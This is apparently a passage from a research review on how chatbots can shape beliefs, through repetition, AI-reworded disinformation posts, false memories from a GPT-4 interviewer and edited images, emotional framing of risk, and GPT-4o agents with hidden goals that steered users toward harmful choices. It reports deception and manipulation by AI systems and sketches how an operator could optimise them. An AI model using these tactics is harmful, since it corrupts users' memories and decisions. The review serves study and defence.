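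Across 24 pairs of statements and three preregistered experiments, false claims made the statements they contradicted seem less true and the statements they implied seem more true. In the second experiment, 286 people rated how interesting the claims were after being warned that some were false. The effect on the implied and contradicted statements was about as large as the ordinary illusory truth effect. It was smaller in the third experiment, where the researchers took more care to ensure that participants understood the instructions. This is good evidence that exposure can change beliefs, although fluency may also contribute to the effect. Someone who repeats one false claim may therefore influence opinions about other claims they never mention.

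### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It included only studies in which people had encountered a statement once before the test, so it estimates the effect of a single repetition.

Small studies in this field tend to report larger effects than big ones, probably in part because of publication bias. According to the *Peer Review File* for the article, the first version did not correct for this, and a reviewer asked for a correction. The method that Ye and colleagues then used fits the equation

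effect size = a + b × (standard error)²

to the results. The standard error measures how imprecise a study is, so a is the effect one would expect from a perfectly precise study. The corrected estimate was g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. One can interpret g in the same way as d, so a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time.

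This estimate is fairly robust but not exact. Many studies did not report all the figures needed to calculate an effect size, and different assumptions about the missing figures gave estimates from 0.35 to 0.44. The correction is also less accurate when studies differ a lot, as these did. Nearly all the studies took place in Europe or North America.

The effect depended strongly on what people did when they first saw a statement.

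| Condition | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|
| Read or listened passively at first exposure | 0.47 |
| Did a task unrelated to truth at first exposure | 0.42 |
| Judged truth at first exposure | 0.10 |
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 |
| News headlines | 0.17 |
| Test immediately after exposure | 0.46 |
| Test more than a week after exposure | 0.25 |

These averages come from groups of studies that may also differ in other ways. After Ye and colleagues accounted for this, the effect still differed significantly between judging truth and the other two tasks, and between ordinary statements and headlines. The evidence on delay is less clear, because the effect after more than a week did not differ significantly from the effect later the same day. The smaller effect for headlines matters because headlines resemble political misinformation more than trivia does. Ye and colleagues suggest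 that the effect may be smaller because people read social media more cautiously and because researchers did not always choose headlines whose truth was uncertain.

Repeating a statement had a similar effect whether the statement was true or false, and whether the repetition was word for word or a paraphrase. But only 16 of the 366 effect sizes came from paraphrases. Earlier studies found that the effect persists when people receive a reward for accuracy and even when they know the relevant facts.

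### Counting the same report three times

Suppose someone is undecided about a claim, so their odds are 1 to 1, and a report from a fairly reliable source doubles the odds that it is true. Three independent reports of this kind would justify odds of

2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1,

or 89% confidence. But if the second and third reports are copies of the first, they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds should be

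2 × 1 × 1 = 2 to 1,

or 67% confidence. A person who mistakes the copies for independent reports ends up with odds four times too high.

Real people may not make such a large mistake, and researchers cannot directly convert ratings on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true" into odds. A repeated claim can also deserve some extra belief. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that giving repeated statements more credence improves accuracy when a source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors, presumably because an honest speaker is less likely to make the same error twice. The argument does not apply to a program that repeats a claim because someone told it to.

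### Rewording a repeated claim

Online campaigns often post the same message from many accounts, a tactic known as "CopyPasta". Readers who notice the identical wording may realise that the posts have a common origin. They may also conclude that someone is trying to persuade them, and start to resist the message. Earlier research found that very frequent repetition can reduce a message's credibility for this reason. If the wording varies, the posts may look like the independent opinions of several people. In the example above, rewording would make a person more likely to count the copies as three reports.

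In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with posts from two American disinformation campaigns. #StopTheSteal claimed the 2020 presidential election had been stolen, and #Plandemic claimed an elite group was using the coronavirus and a potential vaccine to gain money and power. The researchers found copied tweets from both campaigns and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo reword them, calling the result "AIPasta". Its vocabulary was 44% more varied than that of the copied posts, and it scored only about 7% lower on a measure of similarity in meaning.

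They then randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to see copied posts, reworded posts or control posts on both topics. In the first two groups, seven of the ten posts on each topic repeated the campaign's message. After each set, participants rated the truth of a specific claim from the posts, a related claim and the campaign's broad narrative. They also said how many people they thought agreed with the narrative, whether the posts were meant to persuade, and whether they would share one. The researchers had registered the following hypotheses in advance, though they later changed the wording of some.

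| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| H1: Both kinds of repetition increase belief | Not supported for any of the three claims |
| H2: Rewording increases belief more than copying | Not supported |
| H3: Reworded posts seem less intended to persuade than copied ones | Not supported |
| H4: Both kinds of repetition increase perceived consensus | Supported only for rewording |
| H5: Rewording increases perceived consensus more than copying (a), or equally (b) | No significant difference |
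| H6: Both kinds of repetition improve recall of the claim | No result in the main article |
| H7: People recall reworded claims less well than copied ones (a), or equally well (b) | People recalled reworded claims better |
| H8: Both kinds of repetition make people more willing to share | Not supported; copying made them less willing |
| H9: Rewording makes people more willing to share than copying does | Not supported |

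The experiment does not show that AIPasta makes people in general believe false claims. Belief in the specific claim rose by 0.13 points on a six-point scale compared with the control group, but the confidence interval (−0.02 to 0.29) includes zero. Rewording did make participants think that more people agreed with the broad narrative. People sometimes adopt views they think are common, so this could affect their beliefs later, but the experiment did not test that.

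Even the consensus result does not show that rewording works better than copying. Perceived consensus was 1.73 points higher than in the control group with rewording and 1.20 points higher with copying. Only the increase with rewording was significant, but rewording and copying did not differ significantly from each other.

The explanation based on suspicion also received little support. Participants rated intent to persuade on a six-point scale, giving the copied posts 5.14 and the reworded posts 5.20, so almost everyone thought both were meant to persuade them. Rewording may not have been enough to hide this intent, since seven of the ten posts made the same point. The results for sharing fit the explanation better, because copying made people less willing to share and rewording had no significant effect. But people may also find it pointless to share something they have just seen several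 times. The recall test may have underestimated how much people remembered from the copied posts, since some participants answered only that the posts were copied and pasted.

The researchers also made unplanned comparisons between groups of participants. AIPasta increased belief in the specific claim more among Republicans than among Democrats, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.046) and was one of many such comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. According to the article's text, Republicans felt less persuaded after repetition, but a figure caption gives the opposite result.

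Several features of the design may have hidden an effect on belief. Participants mostly thought the claims were false, and many had probably heard them years earlier. In a standard experiment, people judge repeated and new claims side by side, which makes the repeated ones feel unusually easy to process. Participants in this study did not make that comparison. Dash and colleagues think their results are probably a lower bound because real campaigns last longer. That is uncertain, since few people's feeds would contain so many posts with the same message.

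AIPasta may be more useful for avoiding moderation than for persuading readers. Platforms can look for posts with similar wording, but rewording the posts makes them harder to find. The five AI-text detectors that Dash and colleagues tried on the #StopTheSteal posts did little better than guessing.

### Paying attention to accuracy

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, studied how the effect depends on what people do when they first read a claim. In their first experiment, 527 people, mostly native German speakers, read 60 statements about invented brands. Some statements were labelled as advertising, others were labelled as results of scientific studies, and the rest had no source. For one group, 60% of the statements were labelled as advertising and 20% as study results. The other group saw the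 reverse. After solving arithmetic problems, participants rated the truth of these 60 statements and 60 new ones.

People rated the repeated statements as truer, and the effect was about the same in both groups. They did not rate statements they had seen under an "Advertising" label significantly lower than the other repeated ones. Like the reader in the earlier invented example, participants who had read mostly advertising still gave familiarity as much weight as the other group did.

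The second experiment repeated the first with a new sample of 519 people, except that they rated the truth of each statement when they first saw it instead of only reading it. This time, they later rated repeated and new statements as about equally true. Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remember their first judgement and rely on it instead of on fluency. In support of this, statements labelled as advertising now received slightly lower ratings in the test phase as well. The two experiments used separate samples rather than randomly assigning people to read or judge, but Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis also found a low average effect of repetition in studies where people judged truth at first exposure.

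It is less clear how much this would protect people in everyday life. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday or summarise a report is thinking about the task, and may hardly notice a claim the chatbot makes in passing. This resembles the conditions in which the effect is strongest. Someone who asks whether a rumour is true is more likely to judge the answer's accuracy, but few people do this for every sentence. The protection also fades. Bell and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the effect returned after a week, even though people had initially judged the statements' accuracy.

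Judging a claim helps only if the judgement is right. In Mikell and Powell's first experiment, 300 people began with a true/false quiz. They leaned towards "true" in 72% of their answers, although half the statements were false. Later, they did not rate the false claims from the quiz as noticeably truer than new false claims, so attention to accuracy seemed to have worked. But the claims still influenced their answers about other statements, such as the one about Columbia. Some people may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers, but others may have come to believe false claims they had judged true. A test of only the repeated claims would have missed this influence.

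### Repetition by one chatbot

Most research on the illusory truth effect uses three or fewer repetitions, but a daily chatbot user could encounter a claim far more often. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. In both, statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them. Dash and colleagues cite other work that found a larger effect when repetitions are spread over time, as they would be across separate conversations.

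A chatbot also varies its wording by default, because it writes each answer afresh. Users know that all the answers come from the same chatbot, so they have less reason to mistake them for independent reports. But people often forget where they learned something, and after a few weeks they may remember a claim but not that every mention of it came from one chatbot. Earlier research also found that repeating a claim can make it seem more widely accepted, even when only one source repeats it.

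The effect might also be weaker than these experiments suggest, because a user who notices a chatbot repeating a point may become suspicious, and people who use chatbots for important decisions may check what they are told. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, which describes a collection of data from these experiments, reports that the effect varies considerably from person to person. An average might therefore hide a minority of users who are much more susceptible.

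*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Griffin and colleagues in which an older OpenAI language model rated repeated statements as more true, as people do. If current models do the same, an operator could use one to predict which repeated claims people will come to believe. But a model's ratings are not evidence of how a chatbot affects its users.

None of these experiments followed people who heard the same claim from one chatbot in separate conversations over several weeks. To measure the effect, researchers could randomly vary how many conversations mention a harmless false claim, then later ask users, outside the chatbot, to judge it alongside new claims. They would also need to ask users where they thought they had learned the claim, because a user who remembers that every mention came from one chatbot can still count them as a single report.

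## Memories altered by conversation and images

A person can remember a detail but forget where it came from, and so mistake something a chatbot told them for something they saw. Psychologists call this source confusion. It can happen because people rebuild a memory each time they recall it, filling the gaps with what they expected and what they have heard since. The added parts can feel as real as the rest. A person with a false memory believes they know something first-hand, whereas a repeated claim may seem true because it is familiar.

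The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus has studied memory errors since the 1970s. In one early experiment, she and a colleague showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. The estimates depended on whether the question said the cars had "hit", "smashed into" or "contacted" each other. This is an example of the misinformation effect, in which misleading information received after an event changes how people remember it.

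In her "Lost in the Mall" experiment, Loftus went further and implanted memories of a whole event. A quarter of the participants came to report being lost in a shopping mall as children, which had not happened. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites a larger replication that found a rate of 35%, and a combined analysis of eight such studies, with 423 people, in which 30.4% formed a false memory and another 23% accepted the invented event to some degree. Unlike a chatbot, human researchers were limited in how many people they could reach, because they had to win each participant's trust and guide the interviews.

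### A robbery and an AI interviewer

Chan and colleagues, who included Loftus, tested whether a chatbot could alter people's memories of a crime. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and randomly assigned them to four groups of 50. The control group answered no questions before the memory test. Another group filled in a questionnaire with 25 questions, five of which took a false detail for granted. One was about a security camera at the place where the robbers got out of their car, although they had come on foot. The other two groups answered the same questions in a conversation with what the researchers introduced as a police chatbot. One version followed a fixed script, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-4 to comment on each answer.

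The researchers instructed GPT-4 to confirm any answer that accepted a false detail, and usually to elaborate on it. When one participant agreed that there was a camera, the chatbot praised their attention and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. When another doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records. That participant later reported seeing the tattoo.

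After a short break, all four groups rated whether they had seen each false detail, from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). The researchers counted any rating above 4 as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the participants took the test again.

| Before the memory test | False memories, same day | False memories, one week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Questionnaire | 21.6% | 29.2% |
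| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with GPT-4 replies | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are percentages of answers. People who talked to the GPT-4 chatbot accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details, or 36.4%. The article sometimes calls this the share of users the chatbot misled, which is a different quantity.

On the first day, the GPT-4 chatbot produced significantly more false memories than any other condition. A week later, it differed significantly only from the control group. False memories were about as common as before in the chatbot group, but they had become more common among people who had filled in the questionnaire and had almost doubled in the control group. The memory test itself is a likely cause of the increase in the control group, because it asked whether people had seen the robbers arrive by car and whether one of them had a tattoo. After a week,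 some participants may have remembered the car but forgotten that it came from a question.

Chan and colleagues also report that people who talked to the GPT-4 chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group on the first day, and were still more confident than the control group a week later. But part of this difference may reflect how many false memories people had, rather than how confident they were in them. The researchers calculated confidence by subtracting 4 from the rating, so every false memory should score at least 1. The control group's average was 0.475, so the averages must include zeros where there was no false memory.

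### Honest and misleading discussions

A chatbot can also slip false information into an ordinary discussion. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, asked 180 people to read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short unrelated task, some participants read a summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others discussed the article with a chatbot that used the same model. Half of the summaries and discussions were honest, and the other half mixed false points with true ones. A control group did neither. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether the original article had included certain points, ten of them real and five false.

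People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. It is less clear whether the misleading summary had any effect. According to the study's abstract, it increased false memories, but in a news article about the experiment, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, Hedrih (2026) explains that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each of the five groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

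People who talked to the honest chatbot formed fewer false memories than those who talked to the misleading one, so the false content mattered, and talking to a chatbot can't explain the whole effect. But a discussion may take longer than reading a summary and mention a false point more often, so repetition could explain some of the difference between the misleading discussions and the misleading summaries.

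According to Hedrih, people who talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in their correct memories of what they had read than people in the honest conditions. In the robbery experiment, though, confidence in correct memories was about the same in every group. If this effect is real, an operator could use a chatbot to make people doubt accurate reporting, even if they did not come to believe any particular false claim.

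### What conversation adds to a misleading question

The robbery experiment allows a rough estimate of how much of the effect came from conversation. Compared with the control group, the misleading questionnaire increased false memories by 10.8 percentage points. Asking the same questions through a scripted chatbot added 5.2 points, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4's replies added another 9.6. The questions alone, which could have been asked on paper, therefore account for about two fifths of the total increase of 25.6 points.

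Loftus told The Atlantic in *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* that one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory is to slip a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question. If a question about a camera also mentions a car that was never there, someone trying to remember the camera has little reason to question the car. This may work for the same reason that repeating a claim has a larger effect on people who were not judging its accuracy when they first read it.

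GPT-4's replies confirmed people's answers and often elaborated on them, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of confirmation and elaboration. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research on witness interviews, which found that confirming feedback increased both false memories and people's confidence in them. Elaboration may strengthen these effects by repeating the detail in a new context, because other research they cite suggests that people find it harder to identify the source of a suggestion when they have met it in varied contexts.

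Trust is another possible explanation, since the chatbot claimed to work with the police and to have records of the crime, but participants who considered the AI more trustworthy did not have significantly more false memories. Participants with less experience of chatbots did have significantly more, as did those with more experience of AI in general. These findings are hard to reconcile, because people who use chatbots a lot presumably also have more experience of AI. The analysis included more than a dozen variables, so neither result is strong evidence without a replication.

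MIT Media Lab, where most of the researchers worked, says in its summary of this research that AI systems have an "unprecedented capacity" to distort memory. The experiments do not support this, because none compared a chatbot with a person who gave the same replies. Chan and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which a social robot supplied false words before a memory test. People absorbed 77% of the words into their memories as errors, but the robot influenced them only about as much as a human did. A chatbot's advantage may be that it can interview millions of people cheaply.

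The researchers had to instruct GPT-4 to agree with false answers, but training on user approval can produce similar agreement without that instruction. For example, a user might misremember what a colleague said in a meeting and describe it to a sycophantic chatbot. If the chatbot confirms the account and adds a plausible motive, the user may later remember the colleague making that motive clear in the meeting.

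### Edited photographs and videos

Researchers were implanting false memories with doctored pictures long before AI could produce such pictures. In one study, half of the participants formed a complete or partial false memory after seeing a fake childhood photograph and doing guided imagery exercises over three interviews. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) cites this study and tests whether AI-edited pictures can distort memories without an interviewer.

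The researchers showed 200 people 24 photographs for two minutes. The participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing a second set of pictures. The control group saw the same photographs again. The other three groups saw AI-edited versions, five-second AI-generated videos based on the originals, or videos based on the edited versions. The researchers had edited only 12 of the 24 photographs, for example by adding a military vehicle, removing signs of melting ice or changing a woman's expression. Participants then answered a question about each original photograph, with the relevant part hidden, and the researchers counted wrong answers as false memories.

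| Second set of pictures | False memories | Average number out of 12 | Confidence in false memories (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 18.9% | 2.27 | 4.54 |
| Videos of original photographs | 23.7% | 2.84 | 4.38 |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 3.77 | 5.03 |
| Videos of edited photographs | 38.7% | 4.64 | 5.41 |

People who saw videos of the edited photographs had 2.05 times as many false memories as the control group, or about 2.4 more out of 12. The groups did not differ significantly on the 12 unedited photographs, which suggests that the edits affected memory of particular details rather than memory in general. The evidence is mixed on whether videos distort memory more than still images. The researchers do not report a significant difference in the number of false memories between people who saw the edited photographs and people who saw videos of them, but the video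 group did significantly worse on a score that combined accuracy and confidence.

The participants who remembered a military vehicle had seen one, but in the second set of pictures. Many of them had probably mixed up the two sets, which is a milder error than remembering something they had never seen, but may still be common in daily life. Phone software can remove bystanders from a photograph or combine the best parts of several shots, and someone who looks at the result years later may remember the scene that way.

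The researchers had labelled the pictures as enhanced and conclude that such labels may not be enough to prevent false memories. This seems plausible, since the label did not tell people what had changed. But every group saw a label, so the experiment cannot show whether labelling reduced the effect. Participants who distrusted official information were not significantly less susceptible, and neither were those who knew more about AI filters.

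Edits to people led to the most false memories, at 45.3% in the video condition. The researchers report that edits to backgrounds had the largest relative effect, at 2.2 times the control group's rate, but their averages for backgrounds, 33.3% and 9.5%, imply a ratio of 3.5. This part of the analysis was exploratory and used only a few photographs of each kind, so it is a poor guide to which edits are most dangerous.

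### From these experiments to everyday use

The participants had no personal connection to the robbery, the articles or the photographs. People may be harder to mislead about their own lives because they remember them better. But the "Lost in the Mall" studies implanted childhood memories, and the combined analysis found a higher rate, 46.1%, when the suggestion included information about the person and an imagination exercise but no photograph of the event. The higher rate without a photograph is surprising if pictures make false events more convincing. One possible reason is that people can imagine a scene in whatever way seems most natural to them, while a picture may contain something that looks wrong.

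Each of the chatbot experiments tested only five false details, so one that was unusually easy to believe could have affected the averages considerably. For example, one false detail in Chan and colleagues' test was that a robber put cash into a backpack, which is roughly what most people would expect. Some participants may also have answered "yes" because they believed the chatbot's claims about the crime, without remembering the detail. Asking them how they knew would have helped distinguish belief from memory.

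Only the robbery experiment tested people again after a week. The other two measured memory within minutes, so they show that people confused two recent sources but not that the confusion lasted. All three used AI systems from 2024 or earlier. Newer image tools can make more convincing edits, but a newer chatbot might not confirm false details that it could detect.

None of the experiments used behavioural data to choose the false details, and everyone in a given condition received the same ones. An operator could train a learner model on earlier interviews and search for details that people are likely to accept, much as Li and Yin searched for persuasive explanations. Each answer would show whether the person had accepted a detail, which would give the operator new data during the interview. Details chosen this way might produce more false memories than those the researchers chose, but there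 is no estimate from these experiments of how many more.

Decades of research support the basic misinformation effect, but the evidence that AI strengthens it comes largely from one research group. Its comparison of GPT-4's replies with the fixed script involved two groups of 50 people, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). MIT Media Lab's summary lists the three experiments and their press coverage but no replication by other researchers. Hedrih's 2026 article reports the earlier discussion experiment rather than a new one.

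### False memories as first-hand evidence

People who know a chatbot is unreliable can discount its claims, as the informed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation did, but not once they remember a claim as something they saw or read elsewhere. In MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie*, Pataranutaporn says that people "don't usually question their own memory" and that a deceiver does not need to build a fake New York Times website if people can be convinced that they once read something in the newspaper.

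The robbery experiment gives a rough idea of how much weight such a memory deserves. Suppose that 80% of witnesses who saw a getaway car would report it. That figure is invented, but the experiment provides the rates of false reports. On the first day, the control group accepted 10.8% of the false details, so a report of a car would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.108, or about 7.4. People interviewed by the GPT-4 chatbot accepted 36.4%, which lowers the ratio to 0.8 / 0.364, or about 2.2. A detective who started with even odds should be 88% confident that there was a car if the witness had not spoken to the chatbot and 69% confident if they had, though the witness might sound equally sure in either case.

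A false memory can also affect beliefs about other things. A witness who falsely remembers a car may conclude that the robbers had a driver, and then find it easier to believe that a particular man was waiting outside. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite research suggesting that false memories resist correction and make people more susceptible to further misinformation. Even corrected misinformation can keep some of its influence. But the three AI experiments tested only what people remembered, not whether those memories changed later judgements or decisions.

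The same article describes a case without AI in which a distorted memory had serious consequences. In 1980, a court convicted an American, Steve Titus, of rape. The victim had picked him out of photographs with little confidence, but suggestive identification procedures and further information from the police had made her much more certain by the trial. Months later, new evidence pointed to another man, and she realised her mistake. Titus was cleared, but the conviction had ruined him financially, and he died at 35, just before his lawsuit against the police was due in court.

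## Emotional weighting of risks, people and claims

A chatbot can make something seem safer or more dangerous without mentioning safety, by changing how people feel about it. This works through emotional weighting, which means giving a possibility more or less weight because of the feeling it arouses. Emotional weighting differs from false memory in that a person may have every fact right and still misjudge the risk.

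### The affect heuristic

People usually assume that the more beneficial a technology is, the less risky it is. They see vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and fairly safe, and food additives as risky and not very useful. But people cannot infer much about a technology's risks from its benefits. If anything, riskier technologies should be more beneficial, because governments tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

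In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by consulting one overall feeling about it, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. Someone who likes nuclear power, for example, concludes that its benefits are high and its risks low. One of the researchers, the psychologist Paul Slovic, later contrasted "risk as feelings", a fast and instinctive reaction to danger, with "risk as analysis", which uses logic and evidence. Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005) trace the idea's development in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*.

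To test the idea, Finucane and colleagues asked more than 200 students to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read a short passage about either the risks or the benefits of each technology and rated them again. Those who read about nuclear power's good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not mention any benefits.

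This was only a tendency. About half of the passages changed the judgement they addressed in the intended direction. When they did, the other judgement moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the wrong way 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain.

| Passage | Judgement it did not address | Average change in that judgement |
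|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four results fit the prediction. The exception was that reading about low benefits did not make the technologies seem riskier, perhaps because a dull list of limitations arouses little feeling. The result for high benefits matters most for a chatbot that sells something, because it could lower a customer's estimate of the risk just by praising the product's advantages, and a fact-checker would find no false claim about safety.

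Neither study measured how participants felt about the technologies, so the evidence that feeling caused these changes is indirect. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may simply understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Some passages may also have given readers a reason to change the other judgement. For example, the passage on the benefits of nuclear power said that it reduces dependence on oil from distant countries, which a reader could reasonably see as reducing risk.

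Finucane and colleagues tried to rule out slower reasoning in another experiment, in which 54 students rated 23 activities and technologies. Some had about five seconds for each rating, and the others had as long as they liked. The average correlation between judged risk and judged benefit was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, where −1 means that one always falls as the other rises. This suggests that people rely more on feeling when they have to hurry. But the groups were small, and the difference was only borderline when the researchers calculated a separate correlation for each person.

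### Emotion and probability

Most theories of risky choice assume that people combine how good or bad each outcome would be with how likely it is. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) proposed an alternative that gives emotion a larger role. Emotions may respond little to differences in probability. In a 1975 experiment, people's hearts beat about as fast when they faced a 50% chance of an electric shock as when the shock was certain.

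Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both prizes were certain, 35% chose the kiss, but 70% did when they had only a 1% chance of getting the prize they chose. Reducing both chances equally should not have changed which prize people preferred. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that people are less sensitive to probability when the outcome arouses emotion, so a small chance of a kiss keeps more of its appeal than a small chance of $50.

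One can express this idea with a weighting function, which converts a probability p into the weight that it receives in a decision. A standard version, from Tversky and Kahneman's later work, is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower values of γ give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In an invented example, γ is 0.7 for money and 0.5 for a kiss. A 1% chance has a weight of 3.8% for money and 8.3% for the kiss, while a 99% chance has a weight of 95% for money and 83% for the kiss. Raising the chance from 1% to 99% makes the money count 25 times as much, but the kiss only 10 times as much.

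The kiss experiment did not replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated it with 7,218 people. This time, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's atlas lists no other replication. *A shocking experiment* (2007) also counts against the theory. In that study, people chose between lotteries with real electric shocks as outcomes. They weighted the probabilities much as people in earlier studies had weighted them for losses of money.

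The best evidence in favour comes from choices about medicines. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, first asked 40 students how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects. Take a student who would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. She might have to choose between a drug with a 15% chance of causing fever and one with a 10% chance of causing insomnia. In a matching problem, she would choose between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. By her own valuation, the expected losses are

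0.15 × 20 = 3.00 francs for fever, and 0.10 × 25 = 2.50 francs for insomnia.

She should therefore accept the risk of insomnia. Someone who ignores the probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes will choose fever instead.

Students chose the option with the better expected value in 61.0% of the money problems but only 49.4% of the drug problems. On average, they reversed their choice between the two versions of a problem 46.4% of the time. Random choices would produce similar figures for the drugs, so the students may just have found those problems confusing, but neglect of probability is a more likely explanation than confusion alone. When Pachur and colleagues recorded which information people looked at in a later experiment, people paid less attention to the probabilities when choosing between drugs.

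Together, these studies suggest that emotional outcomes can draw attention away from probabilities, but not that they always do. An operator could exploit this by describing a rare side effect in distressing detail. The customer might then fail to consider how unlikely the side effect is, even if the same reply gives its true probability.

### Emotional memories

Emotional events are usually easier to remember than neutral ones, so they can also distort people's estimates, as vivid stories of failed operations do. People may also be too confident in their memories of such events. Talarico and Rubin (2003), in *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*, questioned 54 students on 12 September 2001 about how they had heard of the previous day's terrorist attacks and about an ordinary recent event. When the students described both again weeks or months later, their accounts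 of hearing about the attacks had become inconsistent about as fast as those of the ordinary event. But they still found their memories of hearing about the attacks vivid and believed they were accurate.

### What a chatbot can detect

A chatbot's records contain what a user wrote, when they sent each message, how quickly they answered, and what they did after each reply. An operator could use these to estimate the user's mood, but mood is hard to infer from words. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into People's Subjective Experience of Emotion?* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) compared the emotion words in young adults' Facebook posts with their reports of how they felt during the day, and found that neither predicted the other. A current LLM processes whole sentences, so it should do better than a word count, but it cannot detect a feeling that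 did not affect what the person wrote or did.

Even a fairly good detector of anxiety would often be wrong about individuals. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are anxious, and a detector flags 80% of them along with 20% of everyone else. It will flag 40 anxious users and 190 others, so only about 17% of the flagged users are anxious. A doctor could not rely on such a detector, but an advertiser might still use it, since sending an alarming message to the wrong person costs almost nothing.

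An operator may be able to exploit emotions without identifying them. A learner model could learn that people who send short messages late at night are more likely to buy something after a worrying reply, without data on whether they are anxious. An adversary could then vary the emotional tone of replies to find the tone that makes the target action most likely, as Li and Yin did with explanations.

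Catching people in the right mood may be less useful than making them feel something about the product itself. Researchers call a feeling incidental if it has nothing to do with the judgement being made, and integral if it comes from the thing being judged. Alempaki and coauthors tried to influence risk-taking with incidental feelings in experiments with more than 1,900 people. Prompting participants with a good or bad experience had no systematic effect on the risks they took. People who felt better did take more risks, but other differences between cheerful and gloomy people could explain that correlation.

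### Three AI agents and a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested whether a chatbot with a hidden goal could lead people to worse decisions. They randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional problems and to one of three agents, all based on GPT-4o, with about 39 people in each of the six groups.

The financial problems were choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. Each had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product over budget or a cheap offer with a costly subscription. The emotional problems were low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. The good option was dealing with the problem actively, and the harmful ones were withdrawing, venting without reflecting, and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options,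 talked to their agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

The neutral agent had instructions to help the user. The manipulative agent had a secret goal of steering the user to one of the harmful options, and a scoring system that rewarded it for doing so. The third agent had the same goal and scoring system, plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychological research.

| Agent | Switched to a harmful option (financial) | Switched to a harmful option (emotional) | Switched to the best option (financial) | Switched to the best option (emotional) |
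|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative with tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different rates of switching to a harmful option in financial decisions, 62.3% with the manipulative agent and 35.8% with the neutral one. The table uses the figures from the results section, which fit the effect sizes reported there.

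The list of tactics made no detectable difference to people's decisions, and its effect on their ratings was inconsistent. Compared with the neutral agent, the agent with tactics lowered ratings of the best financial option more than the manipulative agent without tactics did (d = 0.84 against 0.59), but it lowered ratings of the best emotional option less (d = 0.54 against 0.66).

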